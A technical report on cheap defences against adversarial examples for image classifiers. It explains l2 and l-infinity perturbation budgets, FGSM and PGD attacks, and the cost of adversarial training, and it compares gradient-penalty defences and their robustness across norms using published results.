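# Cheap adversarial defences without adversarial training, under l2 and l-infinity attacks

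## Attacks, norms and adversarial training

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Modern neural networks do this accurately on ordinary pictures, but a change too small for a person to notice can make them return a wrong label. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example, and a method that helps a classifier withstand such pictures is called a defence. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which an algorithm attacks the current network at every training step and the network learns the correct labels for the attacked pictures. This works comparatively well but multiplies the computation needed for training. Other defences need less computation because they leave out the attacks. Some change the labels from which the network learns, and others add a penalty that limits how fast the network's output changes as the pixels change. How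 much protection these defences give depends on how one measures the size of a change to a picture and on how strong the attack is.

### Logits, loss and the size of a perturbation

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 of them (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). A picture from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has 784. Call the list x. The network turns x into one score z for each class, and these scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

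pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier returns the class with the highest probability. Training also needs a measure of the network's error on a picture, usually the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p(y), where y is the correct class. Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41. If a small change to the picture moves the logits to 1.3, 1.6 and 0, the probability of the correct class drops to 0.38, the loss rises to 0.96, and the classifier returns the second class, which now has probability 0.51.

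Training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's weights and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss, using the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels. This derivative is the loss gradient, written g below. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for differentiating a network, computes both derivatives.

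An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a cat with a dog, so the problem needs a limit on the change. The perturbation δ is the list of changes to the pixels. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition, in which a network is robust at an input x if its highest-scoring class stays the same for every δ whose norm is at most a budget ε. An adversarial example is an x + δ within the budget that the classifier mislabels.

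This work mainly uses two norms to measure a perturbation δ. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel, and the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a four-pixel image, the perturbation (3, −4, 0, 0)/255 has an l-infinity norm of 4/255, or about 0.016, and an l2 norm of √(9 + 16)/255 = 5/255, or about 0.020. The perturbation (4, −4, 4, −4)/255 has the same l-infinity norm, but its l2 norm is 8/255. An l-infinity limit lets the attacker change every pixel by the maximum amount at once, while under an l2 limit, each additional pixel changed leaves less room to change the others.

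*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) motivates the l-infinity budget by the limited precision of digital pictures. These often store each pixel in 8 bits and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to a smaller change. The budgets now in common use are larger. The usual one on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so each pixel value may move by up to 8 units on the scale from 0 to 255. Some papers write this as 8 and others as 0.031, so a budget is hard to interpret without its norm and pixel scale. Budgets also have an upper limit, because an attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any picture uniformly grey.

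### FGSM and PGD

For a small enough perturbation the loss changes almost linearly, by about δ · g, the sum over all pixels of the change times the gradient there. The best one-step attack is therefore the δ that makes this sum as large as the budget allows. The answer differs between the two norms, and *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives both in closed form:

- l-infinity: δ = ε · sign(g)
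- l2: δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Under l-infinity, no pixel's change limits any other's, so each one moves the full distance ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Under l2 the attacker has one length to spend and gets the most from it by pointing the whole perturbation along the gradient. Suppose g = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0.01). With an l-infinity budget of 4/255 the attack is (4, −4, 0, 4)/255, and the fourth pixel moves as far as the others although the loss hardly depends on it. With an l2 budget of 5/255 the attack is about (3, −4, 0, 0.1)/255. (The loss increase also depends on a different norm of the gradient in each case, the dual norm.)

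Goodfellow and his co-authors named the l-infinity version the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives the l2 version's name as "Fast Gradient L2". Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that such a crude step succeeds because networks behave too linearly. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, FGSM shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels, while the l-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε. On MNIST, with pixels from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

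A single-step attack is only as good as its linear approximation of the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. (The attack increases the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate.) *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the reference attack for l-infinity. With a step size α and K steps, it runs as follows.

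1. Start from a random δ inside the budget. Some implementations start from δ = 0.
2. Compute the loss gradient g at the current picture x + δ.
3. Take a step. For l-infinity, add α · sign(g) to δ. For l2, add α · g / ‖g‖₂, so that α is the length of the step.
4. Project back into the budget. For l-infinity, clip every entry of δ to lie between −ε and ε. For l2, multiply the whole of δ by min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂), which leaves a short perturbation alone and shrinks a long one to length ε.
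5. Clip x + δ to the valid pixel range. This can only shrink the perturbation, because the original pixels already lie inside the range.
6. Return to step 2 until K steps are done.

The two projections affect a perturbation's direction differently. Suppose a step has produced δ = (6, −8, 0, 0)/255. An l-infinity budget of 4/255 clips it to (4, −4, 0, 0)/255, which changes its direction. An l2 budget of 5/255 halves it to (3, −4, 0, 0)/255, which keeps the direction. Published versions of PGD under l2 differ in the step they use. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) combines the l2 rescaling above with the sign step, whereas *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) normalises the gradient.

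PGD's extra steps make it a stronger attack than FGSM. Against a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, FGSM left 56.1% of the test pictures correctly classified, seven steps of PGD left 50.0%, and twenty left 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That was optimistic as a general rule, because plain PGD can overestimate a model's robustness. *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (Picot, Messina and colleagues, 2021) points out this problem, and evaluations now tend to use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

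### What the attacker knows

Computing g requires the network's weights. A white-box attacker has these, the architecture and the training data, and is the hardest to defend against. Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry*, also test a simple gray-box attacker, who knows the architecture and the training data but not the weights. This attacker trains a substitute network on the same data, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the resulting pictures to the real target. This works because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. A black-box attacker knows even less and, in the version Picot and colleagues describe, can only submit pictures and read the predictions.

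Accuracy can differ widely between these settings. On the same CIFAR-10 network, seven-step PGD with access to the weights left 50.0% accuracy. When Mądry's group instead computed the attack on an independently trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%, and with a copy trained only on clean images it was 86.0%, close to the 87.3% the network scored with no attack. The group calls these transferred attacks black-box, but they are gray-box by the definitions above. High accuracy against transferred attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and a robust accuracy figure needs to be reported with the attacker's access to the model as well as the perturbation budget.

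### Adversarial training and its cost

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of the average, over pictures x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss, and the defender chooses weights to minimise that maximum. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates the solution. For each batch of training images, the algorithm runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the images with the attacked versions, and then updates the weights as usual. This update isn't obviously correct, because it treats δ as fixed although the best δ changes with the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for smooth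 functions, the gradient computed at the inner maximiser gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks violate the theorem's assumptions, because their activation functions have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. As evidence that the method still works, Mądry and colleagues report that the adversarial loss fell steadily throughout training.

Adversarial training needs an attack that uses the gradient, and random noise of the same size is no substitute. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this early on by training an MNIST network on an equal mix of the loss on clean pictures and the loss on FGSM pictures, recomputing the FGSM pictures as the weights changed. The network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise instead had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. A random perturbation has, on average,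 no component along any given direction, so it almost never pushes a picture the way an attacker would.

Adversarial training with PGD takes more computation than ordinary training because of its inner loop. An ordinary update takes one forward pass through the network to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient for the weights. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass, because it uses the gradient at the point the previous step reached. An update with K attack steps therefore takes K + 1 gradient computations instead of one. Mądry's group used 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, or 8 and 41 gradient computations per update. The steps must run one after another, so extra hardware cannot run them in parallel. By the time the same picture comes up again, the weights have changed and the old perturbation is out of date.

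Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Under twenty-step PGD, the adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy, while an ordinarily trained network keeps almost none. Even so, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, still call adversarial training the most effective empirical defence, and Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, describe it as the standard against which researchers measure new proposals. In their view, the field has an effective defence, but its drawbacks are too great.

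The obvious way to reduce the computation is to use fewer attack steps, but this can fail badly. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with between 1 and 16 PGD steps at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and measured how far the loss near a training picture departed from a straight-line approximation. The departure was on the order of 10 with one or two steps and on the order of 0.1 with four or more. Training against a weak attack had made the loss surface highly nonlinear, so that weak attacks fail but stronger ones still succeed. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, catastrophic overfitting: within a few epochs (passes through the training data) of single-step training, accuracy against multi-step PGD can collapse to nearly 0% while accuracy against FGSM rises sharply, sometimes past the clean accuracy. Its method varies the size of the single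 step to prevent this, and is part of a line of work on making one-step training safe.

### What counts as a defence without adversarial training

Single-step methods need less compute, but they still attack the network at every update, unlike the defences covered here. This report treats a method as adversarial training if any part of its training procedure uses images perturbed by an attack, whatever the method is called and however few steps the attack takes.

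Some methods that look like plain penalties fail this test. TRADES, introduced by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, adds a term to the clean loss that compares the network's output on the clean picture with its output on the worst perturbed picture within the budget, which an attack must first find. FIRE, the Fisher-Rao regularisation of Picot and colleagues, fails for the same reason, since it keeps the worst-case search and changes only how the distance between the two outputs is measured. Its name makes it easy to confuse with the Fisher-information penalties that do belong here, but Picot and colleagues present it as adversarial training.

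Local linearity regularisation, proposed by Qin and colleagues, is excluded because its penalty applies at the perturbation where the linear approximation of the loss is least accurate, and finding that perturbation requires a gradient search. Johnson and Rim list it among the methods that need no inner search, but add that it reduces the number of PGD steps. The original paper confirms that the method still uses an inner search, though a shorter one.

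Distillation from an adversarially trained teacher is harder to classify. In distillation, one network, the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The student may be trained without any attacked pictures, but this report excludes the method because the teacher was trained on them and the student's robustness comes from the teacher. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) reports results on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step l-infinity PGD attack. An adversarially trained teacher kept 44.46% accuracy, and a student of the same architecture, distilled on clean pictures only, kept 40.13%. With an ordinary teacher, the student kept 0.0%. Robustness does not always transfer, since a larger adversarially trained teacher with 45.75% robust accuracy produced a small student with 5.46%. Someone who already has a suitable robust teacher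 can get a robust student this way with little extra computation, but someone has to train that teacher adversarially first.

Four families of defence remain. The first softens the outputs. In defensive distillation, a network learns from the probabilities of an ordinarily trained teacher instead of hard labels, and related methods smooth the labels directly. Loss-gradient penalties add the size of g to the training loss, so that a small change to the pixels raises the loss less. Jacobian penalties add the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all the network's outputs (logits or probabilities, depending on the method) with respect to the pixels. Fisher-information penalties measure how fast the whole predicted distribution changes as the picture changes, and one variant, partial isometry, pushes this rate towards a fixed value in the directions that affect the output. The penalties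 need derivatives beyond those of ordinary training, but no search for a worst-case picture.

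## Why a defence can hold under one norm and fail under the other

A gradient penalty uses a norm to reduce the loss gradient, which has 3,072 entries on CIFAR-10, to one number. The right norm for the gradient depends on the norm that limits the attacker. With the wrong norm, training can make the penalty small and still leave the network easy to attack. The first-order approximation behind FGSM explains why, and a classifier with four inputs is enough to show the effect.

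### The dual norm of the gradient

Putting each one-step attack back into the first-order estimate δ · g shows how much it raises the loss. Under l-infinity, δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), so every pixel contributes ε|gᵢ| and the total is

δ · g = ε Σᵢ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

Under l2, δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂, and the total is

δ · g = ε (g · g) / ‖g‖₂ = ε‖g‖₂

No other perturbation within the budget gives a larger sum of the terms δᵢgᵢ. Under l-infinity, no term can exceed ε|gᵢ|. Under l2, the sum equals ‖δ‖₂ · ‖g‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between δ and g, which is at most one. The largest possible sum is therefore the budget times the gradient's l1 norm (the sum of its absolute entries) under l-infinity, and the budget times its l2 norm under l2. For the gradient (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0.01), these norms are 0.71 and about 0.50, so an attacker can raise the loss by about 0.011 with an l-infinity budget of 4/255 and by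 about 0.010 with an l2 budget of 5/255.

The general rule appears in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018). An attack with budget ε in the lp norm raises the loss, to first order, by ε times the lq norm of the gradient g, where lq is the dual norm of lp, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. The l2 norm is its own dual, while l1 and l-infinity are duals of each other. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues stress that the dual norm enters only because the attacker matches each pixel's change to the gradient, so that all the contributions have the same sign. If every pixel instead moves by ε in a random direction, the contributions partly cancel, and the typical change in the loss is only ε‖g‖₂, up or down.

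The rule also yields a defence that adds ε times the dual norm of the gradient to the training loss, without generating attacks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, to first order, one-step adversarial training has the same effect. Training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images amounts to adding (ε/2)‖g‖₁ to the clean loss, and the same mix with one-step l2 attacks amounts to adding (ε/2)‖g‖₂. The pairing also applies to penalties on the Jacobian. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (Wu and Li, 2024) matches the sum of squared entries to l2 attacks and the sum of absolute entries to l-infinity attacks.

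### Two classifiers that an l2 penalty cannot tell apart

In a simple example, two linear classifiers each compute a score w · x + b for a picture with four pixels and return the first class if the score is positive. Classifier A has the weights (1, 0, 0, 0), so it uses only the first pixel. Classifier B has the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so it uses all four equally. Both weight vectors have an l2 norm of 1. Both classifiers give the same picture a score of 0.6, and the example ignores the limits of the pixel range.

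To change the label, an attacker has to lower the score by 0.6. A perturbation of size ε lowers it by at most ε times the dual norm of w, so the distance to the boundary is 0.6 divided by that dual norm. Under l2, the distance is 0.6 for both classifiers. The attacker reaches A's boundary with the perturbation (−0.6, 0, 0, 0) and B's with (−0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3). Under l-infinity, the first perturbation still has size 0.6, but the second has size 0.3. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.4 can therefore fool B but not A.

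A penalty on the l2 norm has the same value for A and B, so it does not favour A during training. A penalty on Fisher information does not favour A either. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2019) derives the Fisher information of a two-valued output whose probability is a logistic function of the score. It equals ‖w‖₂² multiplied by the probabilities of the two values. At a score of 0.6, these probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so the Fisher information is 0.23 for both classifiers. A penalty on the l1 norm does favour A, since that norm is 1 for A and 2 for B.

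The ranking of A and B reverses if the budget limits the l1 norm of the perturbation, which is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The dual norm is then the largest single weight, 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the distances are 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B. Spreading the weights over many pixels protects the classifier against an attacker who concentrates the change on a few pixels, but exposes it to an attacker who changes every pixel.

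With more pixels the gap between l2 and l-infinity grows. For any gradient with d entries,

‖g‖₂ ≤ ‖g‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖g‖₂

The two norms are equal if only one entry is nonzero, as in A. Their ratio reaches √d if all entries have the same magnitude, as in B, where √4 = 2. √d is 28 for MNIST, about 55 for CIFAR-10, and about 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. If an l2 penalty holds the gradient's l2 norm at 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the first-order loss increase under l-infinity can therefore still be anywhere from 0.1ε to 5.5ε.

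### Converting one budget into the other

The same inequality relates the two perturbation budgets. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the l2 norm of the change is at most √d · ε, with equality when every pixel changes by exactly ε. Conversely, a perturbation with an l2 norm of ε cannot change any pixel by more than ε.

The usual l-infinity budget on CIFAR-10, 8/255, fits inside an l2 budget of about 1.74, which is more than three times the usual l2 budget of 0.5. The largest l-infinity budget that fits inside the usual l2 budget is 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. Full robustness to l2 perturbations of 0.5 would therefore guarantee robustness to l-infinity perturbations only up to 2.3/255, not 8/255. Full robustness to l-infinity perturbations of 8/255 would guarantee robustness to l2 perturbations only up to 8/255, or 0.031, because an attacker with a larger l2 budget could use all of it on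 a single pixel value. Neither of the usual budgets contains the other, so robust accuracy in one norm doesn't translate into robust accuracy in the other.

A defence built for l2 can still cover an l-infinity budget if its l2 budget is large enough. Shi-Garrier and colleagues use this approach with partial isometry. Their method measures distances between images with an inner product, which cannot produce the l-infinity norm, so the method cannot target an l-infinity budget directly. To cover changes of up to 0.2 per pixel on MNIST, they set the l2 budget to 28 × 0.2 = 5.6.

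An l2 budget of 5.6 is very large for MNIST. A typical image has an l2 norm of about 9.2, so the perturbation can be about 60% as large as the image. The image's squared norm equals that of about 85 fully white pixels (9.2²), and the attacker can switch 31 pixels (5.6²) between black and white. This is often enough to close the top of a 4 and make it a 9, so a classifier that keeps its answer under every such change will sometimes be wrong. None of these pixel switches fits within the l-infinity budget of 0.2 that the l2 budget was meant to cover.

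A linear classifier with weights w withstands l-infinity changes of up to 0.2 if its score exceeds 0.2‖w‖₁, and l2 changes of up to 5.6 if its score exceeds 5.6‖w‖₂. These conditions are the same when all the weights have equal magnitude, but the l2 condition is 28 times as strict when the classifier depends on a single pixel. An l2 defence with the enlarged budget of 5.6 has to treat every network as if its gradient were evenly spread, so it restricts other networks more than the l-infinity attack requires.

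### Why larger pictures can be easier to attack

Real gradients lie somewhere between the extremes of A and B. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied where they lie and how this changes with the size of the picture. Suppose the gradient has d entries of typical magnitude m. Its l1 norm is then about dm, so an l-infinity attack of size ε raises the loss by about εdm. The gradient's l2 norm is about √d · m, so an l2 attack raises the loss by the same amount if its budget grows with the picture, to √d · ε. For the vulnerability to stay constant as pictures grow, m would have to shrink as 1/d.

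Standard networks usually start training with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps the signal at the same strength from layer to layer. The typical weight then shrinks only as 1/√d. For a single linear unit, m shrinks at the same rate, so εdm grows as √d. Goodfellow and his co-authors had predicted growth proportional to d because they held the average weight fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d rule for a wide class of fully connected and convolutional networks with random initial weights, however the layers are arranged. Their theorems don't cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. The theorems also imply that the l2 norm of the gradient stays constant as d grows. To first order, a larger image therefore helps an l-infinity attacker with a fixed budget but not an l2 attacker with a fixed budget.

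These results apply to untrained networks, so the group also tested trained ones. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels per edge to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, which adds no information. They then trained a separate convolutional network, with the same number of weights, for each combination of picture size and PGD training strength. Clean accuracy did not depend on picture size, but the l1 norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability to l-infinity attacks grew with it. Stronger PGD training slowed this growth and eventually stopped it, but by then it had begun to lower clean accuracy. The gradients were also much larger on test pictures than on training pictures, by a margin that grew in proportion to √d. A penalty that measures the gradient only at the training pictures may therefore not keep it small on test pictures.

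One result from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues counts against the lesson of the two linear classifiers. They trained small convolutional networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 with an l1 penalty on the loss gradient, with an l2 penalty, with one-step attacks in either norm, and with seven-step PGD. After they rescaled the strengths by the √d conversion, all of these methods traced nearly the same curve of vulnerability against accuracy, and the l1 and l2 penalties were interchangeable. They suggest that the entries of the gradient behave like uncorrelated random numbers with the same variance. If so, the two norms are proportional, and reducing one reduces the other. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm is about 0.8√d, or 44 on CIFAR-10. Trained networks would then all resemble classifier B, and l1 and l2 penalties would have the same effect.

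This is good evidence that an l2 penalty gives some protection under l-infinity. It is weaker evidence that the choice of norm never matters, because the attacks in this comparison used an l-infinity budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. The proportionality is also only an empirical pattern in these networks, and training against larger perturbations can produce a network where it doesn't hold.

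### Adversarial training tested across norms

Adversarial training is a useful test of how far protection carries over from one norm to another, because it is the strongest defence available in the norm it trains on. Comparing networks across norms requires a single figure. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) let the attacker choose the worst perturbation for each picture from all the permitted norms. Union accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly against this attacker. It can't exceed the lowest of the separate robust accuracies and may be well below it. If a network keeps 60% under l2 and 50% under l-infinity, its union accuracy may be anywhere from 10% to 50%, because the pictures it classifies correctly under one norm may not be the same as those under the other.

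Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data no classifier can do well on this measure. In their example, an input has one strong feature, which matches the label (+1 or −1) with high probability, and many noisy weak features, whose averages are each shifted towards the label by a small amount η. With 784 weak features and η = 0.071, the sum of the weak features gives the right label about 98% of the time. An l-infinity attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.14, can shift the averages of all the weak features towards the wrong label, but can barely change the strong feature. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature's sign but has little effect on the sum of the weak ones.

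Positive examples after the l-infinity attack have exactly the same distribution as negative examples after the l1 attack. In both, the strong feature points mostly to the positive class and the weak features lean to the negative one. Because the correct labels are opposite, a classifier that gains accuracy on one kind of input loses the same amount on the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, and its union accuracy cannot exceed 50%, which a classifier that ignores its input also achieves.

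The argument extends to other pairs of dual norms, but l2 is its own dual, so the argument does not establish a conflict between l2 and l-infinity. For that pair, Tramèr and Boneh cite earlier work that found a trade-off for data lying on two concentric spheres. Both constructions are much simpler than photographs, so experiments are needed to determine how far the conflict extends to real images.

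The fullest l2 and l-infinity results come from Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. They trained networks against PGD in one norm, then attacked them in l-infinity, l2 and l1 on the first 1,000 test images. They used both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, mostly with ten random restarts. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the l-infinity, l2 and l1 budgets were 0.3, 2.0 and 10 on MNIST, and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MSD (multi steepest descent) is their own method, which trains against all three norms together.

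| Data | Trained against | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l-infinity | 99.1 | 90.3 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| MNIST | l2 | 99.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 | 43.4 | 0.4 |
| MNIST | all three (MSD) | 98.3 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | all three (MSD) | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

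On CIFAR-10, l-infinity training protects against l2 attacks much better than l2 training protects against l-infinity attacks. Under l2 attacks, the l-infinity-trained network scores 57.3%, close to the 61.6% of the l2-trained network. Under l-infinity attacks, the l2-trained network scores only 28.3%, compared with 50.7% for the l-infinity-trained one. The budgets partly explain this. An l-infinity change of 0.03 can have an l2 norm of up to 1.66, more than three times the l2 budget of 0.5, so l-infinity training exposes the network to perturbations that are large in both norms. The l2 budget, when spread evenly over the whole image, changes each pixel by only 0.009.

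On MNIST, l-infinity training gives little protection against l2 attacks, even though an l-infinity change of 0.3 can have an l2 norm of 8.4, more than four times the l2 budget. The trained network keeps 90.3% accuracy under l-infinity attacks but only 13.6% under l2 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh, using the same three budgets, found 91.1% and 11.3%, and a network without any defence kept 8.5% under the same l2 attacks. Comparing budgets therefore does not predict whether protection will carry over, because this also depends on how the network achieves its robustness. With l-infinity training on MNIST, the network learns a shortcut that helps only against l-infinity attacks.

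Training against several norms directly is possible, but it sacrifices some robustness and takes more computation. Tramèr and Boneh attacked each picture in every norm, then trained either on the most damaging result or on all of the results. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 in l-infinity and 2000/255 (about 7.8) in l1, training on the most damaging result gave a union accuracy of 61.1%. Networks trained against a single norm kept 71.0% under l-infinity and 66.2% under l1, so a network that lost nothing by combining the norms could have reached 66.2%. On MNIST with three norms, the best union accuracy was 52.4%. The computation needed for the attacks grows in proportion to the number of norms.

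MSD merges the attacks into one. At each step it computes the best l-infinity, l2 and l1 steps from the current perturbation, projects each result back into its own budget, and continues from the one with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 the union accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for the better of Tramèr and Boneh's two methods in Maini and colleagues' reproduction. On MNIST it was 58.4%, compared with 42.1%. The CIFAR-10 figure is only a percentage point below the network's accuracy under l-infinity alone, so the network classifies nearly every picture it gets right under the l-infinity attack correctly under the other two as well. Tramèr and Boneh noticed the same pattern in their networks, which tended to be robust on a given picture either to all the attacks or to none.

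In the CIFAR-10 results, the MSD network is most accurate under l2 attacks. The linear case suggests a reason. Since Σwᵢ² is at most the largest |wᵢ| times Σ|wᵢ|, a linear classifier that withstands an l1 budget of ε₁ and an l-infinity budget of ε∞ also withstands an l2 budget of √(ε₁ε∞). For the CIFAR-10 budgets of ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 0.03, this is 0.6, which exceeds the l2 budget of 0.5. If a classifier is close to linear, defending against l1 and l-infinity at these budgets also defends against l2. For the MNIST budgets, the formula gives 1.73, which is less than the l2 budget of 2.0.

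Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein describe their 2019 defence as provably robust against all lp norms with p ≥ 1. It relies on a regularisation term, so it is closer in form to the penalties than to adversarial training. Their later paper, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), fine-tunes a classifier that is already robust. This reduces the computation needed to add norms, but someone must train the robust classifier first.

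### Where the first-order account stops holding

The dual-norm argument assumes that the loss is linear within the attack budget. Tramèr and Boneh report some evidence that this is a fair approximation for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. They let an attacker use a fraction of an l-infinity budget and the remaining fraction of an l1 budget on the same image. Against a linear classifier, such a mixture is no stronger than the better of the two pure attacks, because its effect is a weighted average of theirs. Against their network, the mixtures lowered accuracy only slightly, from 61.1% to 58.0%, but the l-infinity budget was 4/255, half the usual size.

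How soon the linear approximation fails depends on the norm. The first term it omits is the curvature term, which is at most half the largest curvature of the loss times the squared l2 norm of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, an l-infinity perturbation of 8/255 has an l2 norm of up to 1.74, while the usual l2 budget is 0.5. For the same network, the bound on the curvature term is therefore about 12 times as large under the l-infinity budget. A penalty on the gradient alone can thus miss more of the increase in loss under l-infinity attacks, even when it uses the correct dual norm. The networks that Qin and colleagues trained with one or two PGD steps are an example, since their loss was far from linear at 8/255.

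In the common ReLU network, each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay active, the logits are an exactly linear function of the pixels, up to a constant, but that function changes when a perturbation switches a unit on or off. Johnson and Rim use a linear expansion of such a network around each picture to find the directions in which it is sensitive, and train the network to respond less along them. On MNIST, this matches three-step PGD training for l2 perturbations of up to 2% of the picture's norm, and 40-step PGD training up to 1.2%. For larger perturbations PGD training does better, which Johnson and Rim attribute to the local nature of the expansion. For a picture with a norm of 9.2, 2% is an l2 budget of about 0.18, less than a tenth of the 2.0 used in the experiments across norms.

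The loss gradient can also be small because the classifier is confident, even if it is not robust. Multiplying the weights and the constant b of classifier A by 10 raises the score from 0.6 to 6 but leaves the boundary and every label unchanged, so the classifier becomes more confident but no more robust. With a logistic loss, the l2 norm of the gradient is the probability of the wrong class times the norm of the weights, and it falls from 0.35 to 0.025. For an l2 perturbation of 0.6 that reaches the boundary, the first-order estimate of the loss increase is now 0.015, while the true increase is 0.69. Wu and Li make the general point that a small loss goes with a small loss gradient even if the outputs still change rapidly with the input, and they give this as the difference between penalising the loss gradient and penalising the Jacobian.

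In the extreme case, the gradient is zero even though adversarial examples lie close by. L-infinity training on MNIST produces this effect. Tramèr and Boneh found first-layer filters in their network that ignore a pixel until its value passes a threshold of 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1, so an attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.3 can hardly push any of them across a threshold. An l2 attacker with a budget of 2.0 can raise some 30 background pixels to 0.35 and switch the filters on. But a background pixel starts at 0, where the filter's output is flat, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels to raise. Under l2 PGD, this network kept 78.1% accuracy, while a network trained against l2 attacks kept 74.7%. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels and no gradients, reduced the l-infinity-trained network's accuracy to 14.0% and the l2-trained network's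 only to 81.7%.

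## How robustness is measured, and how weak attacks overstate it

On the l-infinity-trained MNIST network, the Boundary Attack found many adversarial examples that PGD had missed. An adversarial example proves that a picture is vulnerable, but a picture that survives one attack may still be vulnerable to a better one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats every accuracy measured by an attack as an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The exact figure is impractical to compute for most networks, since the problem is NP-hard even for very shallow ones. Certified methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far too low, especially for networks that were not trained for certification.

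### Accuracy at a budget and distance to the boundary

Most papers fix a norm and a perturbation budget and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Others search for the smallest perturbation δ that changes each picture's label and report its average size. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) defines robustness as the average of ‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂, where x is the original picture.

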